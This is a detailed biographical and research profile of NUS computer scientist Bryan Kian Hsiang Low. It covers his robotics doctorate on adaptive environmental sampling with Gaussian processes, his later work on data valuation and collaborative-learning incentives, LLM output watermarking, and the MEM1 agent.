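# Bryan Kian Hsiang Low: career and research from Carnegie Mellon to the National University of Singapore

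## Education, academic posts and personal awards

Bryan Kian Hsiang Low is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS). He works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data. He came to the field from robotics, with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on teams of robots that map their surroundings. He is an associate professor in the NUS Department of Computer Science, where his research group is called GLOW.AI, short for Group of Learning and Optimization Working in AI. The NUS leadership directory page *Assoc Prof Bryan Low* lists his other posts as Associate Vice President (Artificial Intelligence) of the university, deputy director of its AI institute, and director of AI research at AI Singapore, the national programme that funds AI research, builds tools and trains people.

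### From NUS to Carnegie Mellon and back

Low entered NUS in July 1997. According to the dates in his *Curriculum Vitae*, he completed a three-year bachelor's degree in computer science in 2000, with merit and a grade average of 4.65 out of 5, then stayed a fourth year and received upper second-class honours in May 2001. Most profiles mention only the 2001 date. His honours thesis, *Mobile Robots That Learn to Navigate*, was on the subject he worked on for the next decade.

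Low began a research master's immediately afterwards, studying from July 2001 to July 2002 under Wee Kheng Leow and Marcelo H. Ang Jr. His thesis used extended Kohonen maps to plan and control a robot's movements. A Kohonen map is a neural network whose units sit on a grid and, during training, divide up the possible inputs so that neighbouring units respond to similar ones. An extended Kohonen map also stores an output for each unit, such as a motor command, so a robot can use it to convert sensor input directly into movement. The thesis won the Singapore Computer Society's prize for the best MSc thesis in the School of Computing, among 81 research graduates.

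Low spent the first of the two years before his doctorate as a research engineer at NUS, on the same robot vision and control project he had worked on briefly in 2001. He developed ways for groups of robots to divide tasks among themselves as a swarm does. He then helped teach first-year programming. The swarm work won a gold medal in March 2004 at a postgraduate project competition that NUS ran with the Ministry of Education.

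In September 2004 he moved to Carnegie Mellon on an NUS Overseas Graduate Scholarship, which supported him until he finished in August 2009. His degree is in electrical and computer engineering, though he worked on NASA-funded projects at the university's Robotics Institute. Pradeep Khosla and John Dolan supervised his thesis on deciding where a team of robots should take its next measurements.

Low returned to NUS within weeks. By fall 2009 he was teaching the computer science department's course on discrete structures, the earliest evidence of him on the faculty. In April 2010 he began his first project there as principal investigator, with S$165,377 from the Ministry of Education. He represented the assistant professors on the department's executive committee until 30 June 2017 and the associate professors from 16 August 2020, so he was promoted to associate professor, a tenured post,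 at some point between those dates.

Low is an associate professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS), one step below full professor. His post as Associate Vice President is administrative and does not change his academic rank. NUS Computing still listed him as an associate professor in mid-2026, in its news of an Amazon research award. *Bryan Kian Hsiang Low*, his entry in the university's list of doctoral supervisors, gives the same rank and adds a joint appointment in the university's programme in integrative sciences and engineering. The World Economic Forum's outdated profile, also titled *Bryan Kian Hsiang Low*, lists him as an assistant professor.

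### What he works on

Much of Low's research uses the Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown quantity at every point and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. If the quantity is the temperature of a lake, the model treats the temperatures at any handful of spots as random quantities that jointly follow a bell curve. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), sets how closely the temperatures at spots x and x′ track each other, and its value usually decreases with distance.

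Suppose that before any measurements, the model predicts the lake's known average temperature everywhere, with a variance of 1, so the kernel is a correlation. A boat then takes one exact reading at spot x₀, where the water is y degrees above average. The prediction for any other spot x becomes k(x, x₀) · y degrees above average, and the variance there falls to 1 − k(x, x₀)². If the reading is one degree above average, a nearby spot with a correlation of 0.9 has a prediction of 0.9 degrees above average and a variance of 0.19. Farther away, where the correlation is 0.5, the prediction is 0.5 degrees above average and the variance is 0.75.

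The formula for the variance does not include y. As long as the kernel stays fixed, the uncertainty depends on where the boat measures, not on what it finds, so a planner can calculate in advance how much a measurement will reduce the uncertainty. The model's drawback is that, in the standard method, computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the data takes eight times the computation. From 2017 to 2020, Low led a S$737,461 project to make Gaussian processes suitable for large datasets.

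Bayesian optimisation uses such a model to find, in few trials, the best setting of a process that takes a lot of time or money to test. Low's usual example is baking cookies, according to a 2019 news item on his National University of Singapore department profile, *Bryan LOW Kian Hsiang*. A baker wants the best cookie and can vary the sugar and the oven temperature, but each trial uses up a batch. The baker bakes a few batches, scores them, and fits a Gaussian process to the scores. For every untried recipe x, the model gives a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). One common rule is to bake the recipe with the highest value of μ(x) + βσ(x) next, add the result to the data, and repeat. The number β sets how much weight uncertainty gets. If β is zero, the baker keeps making small changes to the best recipe so far and may never find a better one that is very different. A large β leads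 the baker to try unusual recipes because their scores are uncertain.

The procedure doesn't need a theory of cookies, because it treats the process as a black box that takes in settings and gives back a score. It therefore also suits problems that have little else in common. In a project for Panasonic in 2016 and 2017, Low used it to choose the settings that engineers must fix before they train a neural network. In *Learning with Less Data*, a 2022 talk at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, he described moving on from the method's basic difficulties to harder black-box problems, including some in robotics.

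Data-centric AI starts from the other end. Most machine learning research takes the data as given and tries to improve the model; this field keeps the model's design and works on the data by selecting, pricing, tracing or removing them. GLOW.AI's page *Research* counts several lines of work under the heading:

- Data selection is the choice of which examples to train on.
- Data valuation gives each dataset or contributor a number for how much it adds to the trained model, which matters when several hospitals or firms pool their data and want a fair share of the result.
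- Data attribution traces a model's output back to the training data behind it.
- Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, ideally without training it again from scratch.

The page also includes data ownership, knowledge distillation (training one model to imitate another) and domain generalisation (making models that still work on data unlike their training data).

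This last field is Low's newest. His own account of his interests changed between two biographies from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). SCAI's *Bryan LOW* (2023) lists data-centric AI first, but also includes planning under uncertainty and multi-robot systems. By April 2025 he no longer listed multi-robot systems. SCAI's *Bryan LOW* (2025) lists data-centric AI, agents in machine learning, automated machine learning and AI for the sciences.

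### Awards and fellowships

Low's profiles agree on his honours, except for the date of the one they mention most, the Andrew P. Sage Best Transactions Paper Award. The Systems, Man, and Cybernetics (SMC) Society of the IEEE, the international engineering association, gives this award for the best work in the society's research journals, its *Transactions*. The National University of Singapore's leadership directory dates Low's award to 2016, and SCAI gives the same date in the same words. His department profile at the university instead lists it as the award for the best paper of 2006 across all three parts of the *Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics*.

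Low, Leow and Ang published "Autonomic Mobile Sensor Network with Self-Coordinated Task Allocation and Execution" in 2006 and won the IEEE Andrew P. Sage Best Transactions Paper award for it in 2007. In the IEEE SMC Society's list of past winners, *IEEE Andrew P. Sage Best Transactions Paper*, "Kian Hsiang Low" appears under 2007 with Leow and Ang, his master's supervisors, and only other people appear under 2016. A plaque that the IEEE SMC Society (2007) issued in October 2007 for one of the co-authors bears that year and the article's title. The year 2016 is an error, most likely a typo for 2006.

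The winners' list also wrongly names Richard Gilson and Joshua Downs in its 2007 entry, though they were not involved in Low's article. A plaque from the IEEE SMC Society (2008) lists them as co-authors of the following year's winning paper, on using vibration to guide people to a target. The list's compiler probably entered them a year too early.

The Sage award came halfway through Low's doctorate, but the article's subject and co-authors suggest that the work came from his earlier years in Singapore. The article is about mobile sensors that divide tasks among themselves, the topic of his 2004 gold medal. In June 2010, ten months after he finished at Carnegie Mellon, the trade magazine *Unmanned Systems* featured him in its "Ones to Watch". The magazine belongs to the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, an industry body for drones and other robots.

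The World Economic Forum made Low a fellow of its Council on the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, one of its expert groups, from September 2016 to June 2018. The IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society then chose him as a distinguished lecturer for its technical committee on multi-robot systems. Event organisers can request these lecturers as speakers, according to the society's *Multi-Robot Systems*. Low's CV dates his term from March 2019 to February 2022. His department profile lists only the starting month, and the leadership directory lists only the years.

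Low won the School of Computing's Faculty Teaching Excellence Award for 2017–18 and again in 2025. The first award was for his courses on machine learning and on AI planning and decision making, and came in his third consecutive year as a nominee.

### Service to conferences

Low rose from reviewer to area chair and then senior area chair at machine learning conferences. Researchers in the field publish mainly at conferences, so the people who run the reviewing have much the same power as journal editors in other fields. Reviewers read and score each paper. An area chair weighs the reviews for a batch of papers and recommends which to accept, and a senior area chair oversees a group of area chairs.

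Low began his conference service in robotics, as an associate editor for the IEEE's International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in 2011. He held the post again from 2020 to 2023, and the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society (2025) lists him as an editor for the 2022 meeting. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ranked him among the top 5% of its reviewers in 2019 and the top third in 2020, and named him an expert reviewer in 2021. He then became an area chair of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2023 and of ICML in 2024.

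By August 2026, according to *Research*, Low was a senior area chair for ICML 2026 and ICLR 2027 and an area chair for NeurIPS 2026 and AAAI 2027.

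## Doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon: where should robots measure next?

Up to 2009, Low researched where teams of robots carrying sensors should go. At NUS, the robots followed moving targets. At Carnegie Mellon, they mapped a quantity spread over a large area, such as the plankton in a bay, but had only enough energy to visit a small part of that area.

### Dividing work the way ants do

*Autonomic Mobile Sensor Network With Self-Coordinated Task Allocation and Execution* (Low, Leow and Ang, 2006), which won the Sage award, describes a team of small robots that keeps as many moving targets as possible in view. The three had already published the scheme for dividing tasks in 2004, while Low was still at NUS, in *Task Allocation via Self-Organizing Swarm Coalitions in Distributed Mobile Sensor Network*.

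The robots have short-range sensors and no advance information about where the targets will go. The upper layer of the two-layer design assigns each robot to a region, and the lower layer steers the robot within it.

The upper layer distributes robots among regions without a leader or long-range radio. It copies ants, which judge how crowded a place is by how often they meet each other. Each robot keeps a running average of the time between messages from other robots in its region, and another of the time between sightings of new targets. It divides the first average by the second to estimate how much the region needs robots. If a robot hears from a teammate every 20 seconds and spots a new target every 5, its estimate is 4. Robots in the same region also regularly compete in pairs, and a robot tends to win if it has more targets in view and a higher estimate. Winning makes a robot more likely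 to stay, while losing makes it more likely to leave for a region that needs robots more.

The lower layer uses extended Kohonen maps, as Low's master's thesis did. Nearby targets raise the activity of some units in the robot's map of possible movements, while obstacles and other robots lower it. The robot then makes the movement that the most active unit represents. In the older method of potential fields, a robot adds up a pull from each target and a push from each obstacle, and gets stuck where they cancel. Robots using Kohonen maps got past obstacles that trapped robots using potential fields.

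Low and colleagues tested the design in a simulator, with 5, 10 or 15 robots and 30 targets in a 4-by-3-metre arena. On average, the ant scheme kept a larger share of targets in view than fixed sensors, potential fields, the Kohonen maps alone or a scheme in which region leaders bargain over robots. Five of its robots tracked more targets than ten fixed sensors. When the targets fled from the robots, 15 robots still covered 53% of them, while coverage by fixed sensors fell from 34% to 10%. The bargaining scheme matched robots to targets slightly better across the regions but tracked fewer targets, because its robots spent more time travelling.

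### From tracking to mapping

By 2007 Low had turned to prospecting for minerals. In *Adaptive Sampling for Multi-Robot Wide-Area Exploration*, Low, Gordon and colleagues (2007) tested adaptive cluster sampling, a survey technique in which a rich sample leads to more samples next to it. In simulation, their robots found more minerals than earlier methods did, using less time and energy. Because the technique oversamples rich ground, a plain average would overstate the amount of mineral, so the team used estimators that correct for this.

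Low finished his thesis, *Multi-Robot Adaptive Exploration and Mapping for Environmental Sensing Applications*, in the summer of 2009. Besides his advisors, John Dolan and Pradeep Khosla, the committee included Jeff Schneider of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute and Alberto Elfes of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In the thesis, Low pointed out that cluster sampling picks the sites before planning the route, so robots use energy crossing ground they do not sample. This weakness matters less when taking a sample uses far more resources than travelling to the site. For other cases, he wanted to plan the route and the measurements together.

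The thesis is about hotspot fields, in which most readings are low and similar, but a few small areas have extreme readings that vary a lot. Low's main example is plankton density in Chesapeake Bay. Fixed sensors work poorly in such a field because it takes many of them to ensure that some are in a hotspot. A few robots can move to a hotspot, but they have to find it and still have enough range left to measure it closely.

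### Planning a route

Low, Dolan and Khosla (2008), in *Adaptive Multi-Robot Wide-Area Exploration and Mapping*, had introduced the task as the multi-robot adaptive sampling problem, or MASP. It divides the area into a grid of cells. The robots start with some readings, d₀. At each stage they move to neighbouring cells, take readings and add them to the data. After n stages they have the data dₙ, and a Gaussian process fills in the rest of the map. A policy is a rule that turns the data so far into the next moves. The best policy minimises

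E[ Σₓ Var(Zₓ | dₙ) ],

where Zₓ is the unknown value at cell x. This is the expected squared error of the finished map, added up over all cells.

The planner finds the policy by working backwards from the last stage. For every set of data the robots could have before that stage, it picks the move with the smallest expected error. It then does the same for each earlier stage, assuming the robots will make the moves already picked for later stages. A greedy planner considers only the next reading, so it can lead a robot to a good cell from which every later cell is poor.

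A planner could also fix the whole route in advance. Low proved that the best fixed route never has a lower expected error than the best adaptive policy, which can revise the route as readings come in. Intuitively, a robot free to change its route can always keep to the original one.

The drawback is computing time. To score a move, the planner must work out how much the reading would reduce the error at every cell, so a finer map takes longer to plan for. Low's remedy was to replace squared error with entropy, which also measures uncertainty. The aim is now to leave as little entropy as possible in the cells that no robot visits. That still seems to involve the whole map, but entropy obeys a chain rule:

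entropy of all unmeasured cells at the start = expected entropy of the cells on the route + expected entropy of the remaining cells after the readings.

The robots' moves can't change the left side, so minimising the last term is the same as maximising the entropy of the cells on the route. The reward for each move is the entropy of the next cells given the data so far, and the planner can ignore the cells that the route misses. With t stages, A possible moves at each stage and N cells in the map, scoring the moves at one stage takes time of order t³ + At². Using squared error instead of entropy takes time of order t³ + A(t² + Nt) + Nt², which grows with the map's resolution.

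The three authors presented an early version at a workshop in April 2009 as *Information-Theoretic Multi-Robot Adaptive Exploration and Mapping of Environmental Hotspot Fields*. A fuller version followed at that year's International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling as *Information-Theoretic Approach to Efficient Adaptive Path Planning for Mobile Robotic Environmental Sensing*.

Low knew of no practical way to solve either version exactly beyond two stages, because a reading can take infinitely many values. He split the possible readings into a few intervals, which gives lower and upper bounds on the best achievable score. The gap between the bounds limits how far the resulting plan can fall short of that score. Finer intervals narrow the gap but require more computation.

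### When a reading should change the route

Whether adaptive planning helps depends on the model of the field. Hotspot readings are too skewed for an ordinary Gaussian process, so researchers usually model their logarithms. Low had to choose whether to plan for a good map of the logarithms or of the readings themselves.

For example, suppose the model predicts the logarithm of the reading at two sites that no robot has visited. The variance is 1 at both sites, but the mean is 0 at the first and 2 at the second. A normal distribution with variance σ² has an entropy of ½ ln(2πeσ²) nats, which does not depend on the mean. A planner that applies an ordinary Gaussian process to the logarithms therefore gives both sites the same score, about 1.42.

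The planner can instead score the entropy of the reading itself. If the reading's logarithm is normally distributed, the reading is log-normal, and its entropy is the mean of the logarithm plus 1.42. The sites score 1.42 and 3.42, so the robot goes to the second, the likely hotspot. The reading there is harder to guess because its range within one standard deviation on the log scale is 2.7 to 20, compared with 0.37 to 2.7 at the first site.

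Suppose the robot first measures a spot next to the second site, with the same predicted mean and variance as that site and a correlation of 0.9 with it. The variance at the second site falls to 0.19, whatever the reading. Under the ordinary Gaussian process, the second site now scores 0.59, so the robot should go to the first site next, and the planner could have worked this out before the trip. Under the log-normal model, the score is the updated mean plus 0.59. If the logarithm of the reading is 2, as predicted, the second site scores 2.59 and is still the better choice. If the logarithm is 0.5, the updated mean is 0.65 and the score is 1.24, so the robot should go to the first site.

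Low proved the general rule that if the rewards don't depend on the readings, a fixed route is as good as an adaptive one. The rule also applies to simple obstacle maps that treat every cell as independent.

Even with the log-normal model, adaptivity brings no gain when values at different places are unrelated, because a reading gives no information about anywhere else, or when the field is constant, because every possible next reading is equally informative. Low proved that adaptivity helps everywhere between these extremes for one robot making two moves on a grid, with entropy as the measure. In his calculations, with cells 1 metre wide, the gain was largest when the length-scale, the distance over which values stay similar, was moderate. As the hotspots became more intense, the length-scale that gave the largest gain settled at about 1.8 metres.

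### Tests on plankton and potassium

One of the thesis's two closing claims is that adaptive planning that looks ahead can use the clustering of high values to leave less uncertainty in the map than non-adaptive, greedy methods do. Low tested this claim on two sets of recorded data: plankton density in part of Chesapeake Bay in June 2006, with 148 cells, and potassium in the soil of Broom's Barn farm, with 156 cells over 520 by 440 metres.

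The planner fitted its models to readings from 20 random cells. Then one robot sampled 18 cells, or two robots sampled nine each, counting their starting cells. In the adaptive look-ahead policy, only one robot moved at a time, so that every reading could inform the next move. The other policies compared included a greedy one from Guestrin, Krause and Singh. It picks cells by mutual information, which is roughly how much their readings reveal about the unmeasured cells. The table gives the mean squared relative error of the finished maps, where lower is better.

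| Policy | Model for planning | Plankton, 1 robot | Plankton, 2 robots | Potassium, 1 robot | Potassium, 2 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, looks ahead | Log-Gaussian | 0.1827 | 0.2319 | 0.0299 | 0.0213 |
| Adaptive, greedy | Log-Gaussian | 0.2919 | 0.2579 | 0.0457 | 0.0302 |
| Fixed route, looks ahead | Gaussian | 0.4145 | 0.3194 | 0.0434 | 0.0358 |
| Fixed route, greedy | Gaussian | 0.2994 | 0.3356 | 0.0431 | 0.0335 |
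| Fixed route, mutual information | Gaussian | 0.2764 | 0.2706 | 0.0435 | 0.0343 |

In all four cases, the adaptive policy that looks ahead left the least entropy and had the lowest error, 10% to 34% below the next best. With two robots on the plankton field, for example, it left 376.19 nats of entropy, compared with 399.63 for the fixed route that looks ahead. The adaptive policy sent the robots through the hotspots, while the fixed route sent them to sparsely sampled areas.

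Adaptivity alone was not enough, since the greedy adaptive policy had the highest error of the five with one robot on the potassium field. The adaptive policies also all used the log-Gaussian model, while the fixed routes all used the ordinary one. A fixed route planned with the log-Gaussian model would also head for hotspots that show up in the first 20 readings. The test included no such route, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reacting to new readings.

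The saving in time is clearer. For two robots on the plankton field, 10,000 simulated routes took 115 seconds with entropy and 10,340 seconds with squared error, 90 times as long. For one robot, the times were 66 and 2,835 seconds. After those 10,000 routes, the maps made with entropy had lower errors than those made with squared error in three of the four cases. The exception was one robot on the potassium field, where the error was 0.0299 with entropy and 0.025 with squared error.

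### Faster plans for a lake

When an ordinary Gaussian process describes a field well, the robots can plan the whole route in advance. Scoring a move still gets slower as the route grows, because the planner takes every earlier location into account. Low simplified this by considering only the robots' current locations, which is known as a Markov assumption. The thesis's other closing claim is that where values at distant locations are only weakly related, this leaves about as little uncertainty as planning with the full history, in much less time.

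He tested the shortcut on water temperatures from Panther Hollow Lake in Pittsburgh, using a grid of 5 rows and 30 columns that covered 25 by 150 metres. One, two or three robots crossed the lake lengthwise, each sampling one cell per column. In the original data, the length-scale was about 40 metres along the lake and 16 metres across it. Low made three variants of the data by shortening one or both to 5 metres. A full-history planner that looked ahead was too slow to produce good routes, so he compared the shortcut with a greedy planner that used the full history.

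The shortcut left about as much entropy as the greedy planner on all four fields with any number of robots, except when a single robot sampled the field with long correlations along the lake and short ones across it. There the greedy planner spread its samples over all the rows, while the shortcut never sampled the three middle rows after the first column. With one or two robots, the shortcut also had higher mapping errors on both fields with short correlations across the lake. All the mean squared relative errors were tiny, of the order of 10⁻⁵ or less.

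A second shortcut scores each robot separately, so planning time grows more slowly with team size. But it ignores the overlap between the robots' readings, and it tended not to spread the robots out across a column.

Both shortcuts were more than ten times as fast as the greedy planner. One run of either shortcut covers every starting position, while the greedy planner needs a new run for each. Even a greedy run took about a tenth of a second or less on this small grid, so the time saved matters mainly for larger problems.

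Low also proved a limit on how much entropy the first shortcut can lose with one robot, but the proof holds only if correlations are weak or there is a lot of noise. With a length-scale of 5 metres, the correlation between neighbouring columns is about 0.61 before noise. For the proof to cover all 30 columns, the variance of the noise would have to be about 16 times that of the temperatures. The theory explains why the shortcut does better when correlations are weak, but it probably doesn't guarantee the results on the lake.

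### From recorded data to real robots

All these tests used recorded data or variants of it, so no real robot had to carry out a plan. The robots in the tests always reached the cell the planner chose, and the field stayed the same throughout the trip. In practice, plankton drifts while a boat samples it, currents push the boat off course, and a rover on land can slip or misjudge its position. The tests cannot show how much of the advantage would remain under these conditions, or whether the better map would be worth the time robots spend waiting for each other to move.

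Thompson and Wettergreen (2008) had already tested adaptive mapping outdoors in *Intelligent Maps for Autonomous Kilometer-Scale Science Survey*, using a rover at Amboy Crater in California. Their system adjusted its exploration when the rover failed to carry out a plan as intended, and it did better than non-adaptive strategies in a geological survey.

Low's plans for further work were mostly about the method. He wanted to extend the Markov shortcut to the log-Gaussian model and to use cheaper related measurements, such as water temperature and salinity when mapping plankton. He also proposed having robots mark where a pollutant exceeds a legal limit instead of mapping its exact level.

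## Collaborators, students and research at NUS

After joining the NUS faculty, Low continued to work on robots that choose where to measure. In 2011 he published the faster planning method from his thesis with John Dolan and Pradeep Khosla. In 2013 Low, Nannan Cao and Dolan, who was at Carnegie Mellon, presented two planning algorithms in "Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning for Active Sensing of Environmental Phenomena". By then Low was also applying the same statistical tools to traffic. He later used them to tune resource-intensive processes and, from 2020, to work out the value of data.

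### From traffic to data

The traffic work began in 2012 with Jie Chen, then at NUS, and Patrick Jaillet of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They wrote a paper with Low, Dolan and others on predicting traffic with mobile sensors that combine their readings without a central computer and choose where to go next. A road network can produce far more readings than a robot on a lake, too many for a standard Gaussian process to handle quickly. From 2013, Low, Chen and Jaillet also published ways to split the computation among many machines.

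Bayesian optimisation is closely related to the mapping problem in the thesis, but it aims to find the best setting rather than to reduce uncertainty everywhere. In 2016 Chun Kai Ling, Low and Jaillet worked towards a single planning method for both.

Zhongxiang Dai and Quoc Phong Nguyen also appear often among Low's coauthors. Dai, now at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, wrote "Federated Bayesian Optimization via Thompson Sampling" (2020) with Low and Jaillet. Its method lets several parties search for good settings together without sharing their raw data. Nguyen, then at NUS, worked with Low, Dai and Jaillet on "Value-at-Risk Optimization with Gaussian Processes" (2021), which presents a way to find settings that hold up under bad conditions. The methods also have a use in farming. NUS Computing describes a project in which Low's group plans to screen 100 lines of leafy vegetables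 and other plants for those that grow fast and tolerate stress.

Jaillet has been Low's steadiest collaborator outside Singapore. DBLP, a database of computer science publications, lists 37 conference and journal papers by Low and Jaillet between 2012 and 2023, and 24 by Low and Dai, all from 2019 onwards.

The titles in DBLP also show when Low turned to data. He published one conference paper on valuing contributions or rewarding collaborators in 2020, three in 2021, five in 2022 and six in 2023. Rachael Sim and Xinyi Xu, both of NUS, co-wrote many of them. Chuan Sheng Foo of A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, is another regular co-author. Foo, Xu, Low and Zhaoxuan Wu wrote "Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation" (2021), on valuing data without a test set and without rewarding parties for submitting copies. Pang Wei Koh of the University of Washington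 co-wrote the position paper "Data-Centric AI in the Age of Large Language Models" (2024) with Low's group.

### Paying for data with models

Several hospitals may each have too few patients to train a good model of how diabetes progresses. Pooling their records would help, but a hospital with unusually useful records has little reason to share them if everyone gets the same model. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020) proposes giving each party a model whose quality depends on what it contributed. Sim, Yehong Zhang, Mun Choon Chan and Low, all at NUS, wrote the paper.

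The method needs a way to value data. Earlier methods mostly used the accuracy of the resulting model on a shared test set. Hospitals may not agree on one, since one may care most about female patients and another about young ones. Sim and colleagues instead used entropy, as Low had in his thesis. The value of a group's data is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters θ:

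v = entropy of θ before training − entropy of θ after training.

The next step is to divide the credit using the Shapley value, which is a party's average added value over all the orders in which the parties could join. Suppose A's data are worth 2 alone, B's are worth 4, and the two together are worth 8. If A joins first, it adds 2. If it joins second, it adds 8 − 4 = 4, so its Shapley value is 3. B adds 4 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 5.

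If the reward were money, the parties could split the 8 in this way. But a model costs almost nothing to copy, so B can have the full model without taking anything from A. The reward for party i is

rᵢ = (φᵢ / φ*)^ρ × v(all),

where φᵢ is the party's Shapley value, φ* is the largest Shapley value, v(all) is the value of all the data together, and ρ is a number from 0 to 1 that the parties choose. If ρ is 1, rewards are proportional to Shapley values. B gets a model worth 8, and A gets one worth 3/5 of that, or 4.8. Both do better than they would alone.

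These numbers illustrate the formula, but the paper's own measure of value could not produce them. Under the paper's assumptions, two datasets together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values, here 6, because their information may overlap.

Such overlap can make proportional rewards unacceptable. In the paper's example, two parties have data worth 7 and 5 separately but only 8 together. Their Shapley values are 5 and 3, so the proportional rewards are 8 and 4.8. The second party would get a worse model than it could train by itself.

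Lowering ρ solves this by raising every reward except the highest. In the paper's example, the second party gets at least 5 if ρ is about 0.92 or less, and 6.2 if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is zero, everyone gets the full model, so contributing more brings no extra reward. Sim and colleagues proved how low ρ must be to ensure no party does worse than it would alone. They also proved a stricter limit, below which no group of parties would all gain by leaving to work together.

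A trusted central party then makes the models. For each recipient, it adds random noise to the other parties' data but not to the recipient's own. With no noise, the recipient gets the full model, and with unlimited noise, it gets a model based only on its own data. A search finds the amount of noise that gives the model the right value.

### Testing the rewards

Sim and colleagues first tested the scheme on artificial data, with three parties holding 250 points each. Party 1's points covered the whole range of one input, while parties 2 and 3 each covered half. Party 1 had the highest Shapley value, 34.57, compared with 29.24 and 30.78 for the others, and always received the full model. As ρ fell, the other two received better models and their predictions improved.

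The team then divided real data on 442 diabetes patients and on Californian house prices among three parties in many different ways, and split a larger artificial dataset among ten. Most parties predicted better with their reward than with a model trained on their own data, but about 15% of the rewards in the diabetes and housing tests predicted worse. Some parties that contributed less also got models that predicted better than the full model. The scheme guarantees how much uncertainty a model removes, but models that remove more uncertainty are usually, not always, more accurate. The tests also assumed that the parties were honest.

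Privacy was a more basic problem, because every party had to hand its raw data to the central party. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement for some kinds of model. Each party summarizes everything the model needs from its data, adds noise to the summary, and sends only the result. The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that the summary would look much the same with or without any one record.

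Each party chooses its own level of privacy, but more privacy requires more noise, which lowers the expected value of the party's contribution and so its reward. This discourages parties from asking for more privacy than they need. The central party now makes a weaker model by reducing the weight of all the data by a factor between 0 and 1, instead of adding noise. This gave better predictions than extra noise in tests on three datasets. In those tests, the value of one party's contribution and its reward rose as it accepted weaker privacy.

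The new scheme compares each party's reward with a model trained on its noisy summary. A party that needs no privacy when working alone could therefore do better by staying out. The scheme also works only for models that such a summary can describe, and it does not check whether the parties report truthfully.

Two of Low's students, Weida Li and Zhuanghua Liu, have since worked on a weakness of the Shapley value itself. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of the values of all possible groups, so differences between those values can cancel out and leave the scores unchanged. In "Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games", they developed alternatives based on the least core, which divides the total so that the largest shortfall of any group is as small as possible. The paper was runner-up for best paper at the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), ranking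 second among 1,087 submissions, according to NUS Computing's *PhD Students Weida Li and Zhuanghua Liu Win Best Paper Runner-up Award*.

### Tracing generated text to its source

Data valuation credits data for its contribution to a whole model, but an author or publisher may also want to know whose work a particular passage from a language model draws on. In *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed using watermarks to identify the source. Low's co-authors included Dai, Foo and See-Kiong Ng of NUS. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) published the final version as *WASA* in the findings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

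The company that trains the model gives each data provider a watermark of ten characters that are invisible on many common platforms. Each is one of six possible characters, which allows about 60 million different watermarks. The company picks the 20% of each provider's sentences that are most typical of that provider and inserts the watermark at a random point in each. It then trains the model on the resulting text. The model learns which watermark goes with which kind of text, and produces watermarks as it writes.

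The main test used ten academic fields as the providers. Wang and colleagues took 50 sentences from each field's training data, removed the watermarks and had the model continue the text. They counted a new watermark as correct if it belonged to the field the sentence came from. Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, was correct 77.40% of the time, compared with 60.07% for a standard search method. The smaller GPT-2 reached 74.84%. With 50 providers, Llama 2's accuracy fell to 63.15% and the search method's to 26.85%.

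Anyone can remove the watermark by deleting its invisible characters from a text. The company can then feed the cleaned text back into the model to get a new watermark, which was correct 71.60% of the time with GPT-2. Accuracy was still 65.12% after the heaviest attack that also inserted extra words.

The test is easier than a real copyright dispute because every prompt came from a provider's own training sentences, which gave the model a strong clue to the source. The test also shows only that the model links a passage to a particular provider, not that the provider's data caused the model to write it. The method cannot trace text to unmarked data that the model learned from earlier, because the watermarks must be in the training data.

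### Agents with a compact memory

Low's group also works on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. An agent that searches the web usually keeps every query, result and thought in its context, the text the model reads before each step. As the context grows, the agent needs more time and computer memory, and useful facts can become harder for the model to find. In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to replace this record with short notes. The team included researchers from NUS, MIT and the Singapore-MIT Alliance for Research and Technology, MIT's research centre in Singapore.

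At each step, the agent writes new notes that combine what it has learned with its reasoning about what to do next, then searches or answers. After the agent has written its next notes, the program deletes the old notes and search results but keeps the original questions.

Zhou and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and gets a reward for success. They rewarded the agent only for correct answers, not for saving memory, but it could not answer correctly unless its notes kept the facts it needed.

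Each training task combined two questions that took several searches to answer, and the test tasks combined up to 16. The table compares MEM1, which has 7 billion parameters, with Qwen2.5-14B, a general model twice its size that kept its full history. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes, and the peak is the largest number of tokens in the context at any one time.

| Questions per task | Correct answers, MEM1 | Correct answers, Qwen2.5-14B | Peak tokens, MEM1 | Peak tokens, Qwen2.5-14B |
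|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.709 | 0.732 | 640 | 1,560 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 1.55 | 801 | 4,470 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 0.567 | 1,040 | 3,840 |

MEM1 clearly used less memory at every task length. On the longest tasks, it was also more than three times as fast, taking 8.7 seconds compared with 29.7.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than the ratio makes it look. In the longest tasks, MEM1 answered only about 12% of the questions correctly, and it got hardly more answers right in total than in tasks half as long. Its large lead there comes mostly from the collapse in Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy. The scoring may have contributed, since a response with the wrong number of answers, such as 15 answers to 16 questions, got zero however many were right. MEM1, unlike Qwen2.5-14B, had trained under this rule.

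A separate version of MEM1, trained for online shopping, gives better evidence that short notes need not reduce performance. It scored 70.87, compared with 70.80 for an earlier shopping agent with 13 billion parameters, and its peak context was about a third as long. The training method needs tasks whose answers a program can check, so it does not yet suit open-ended work.

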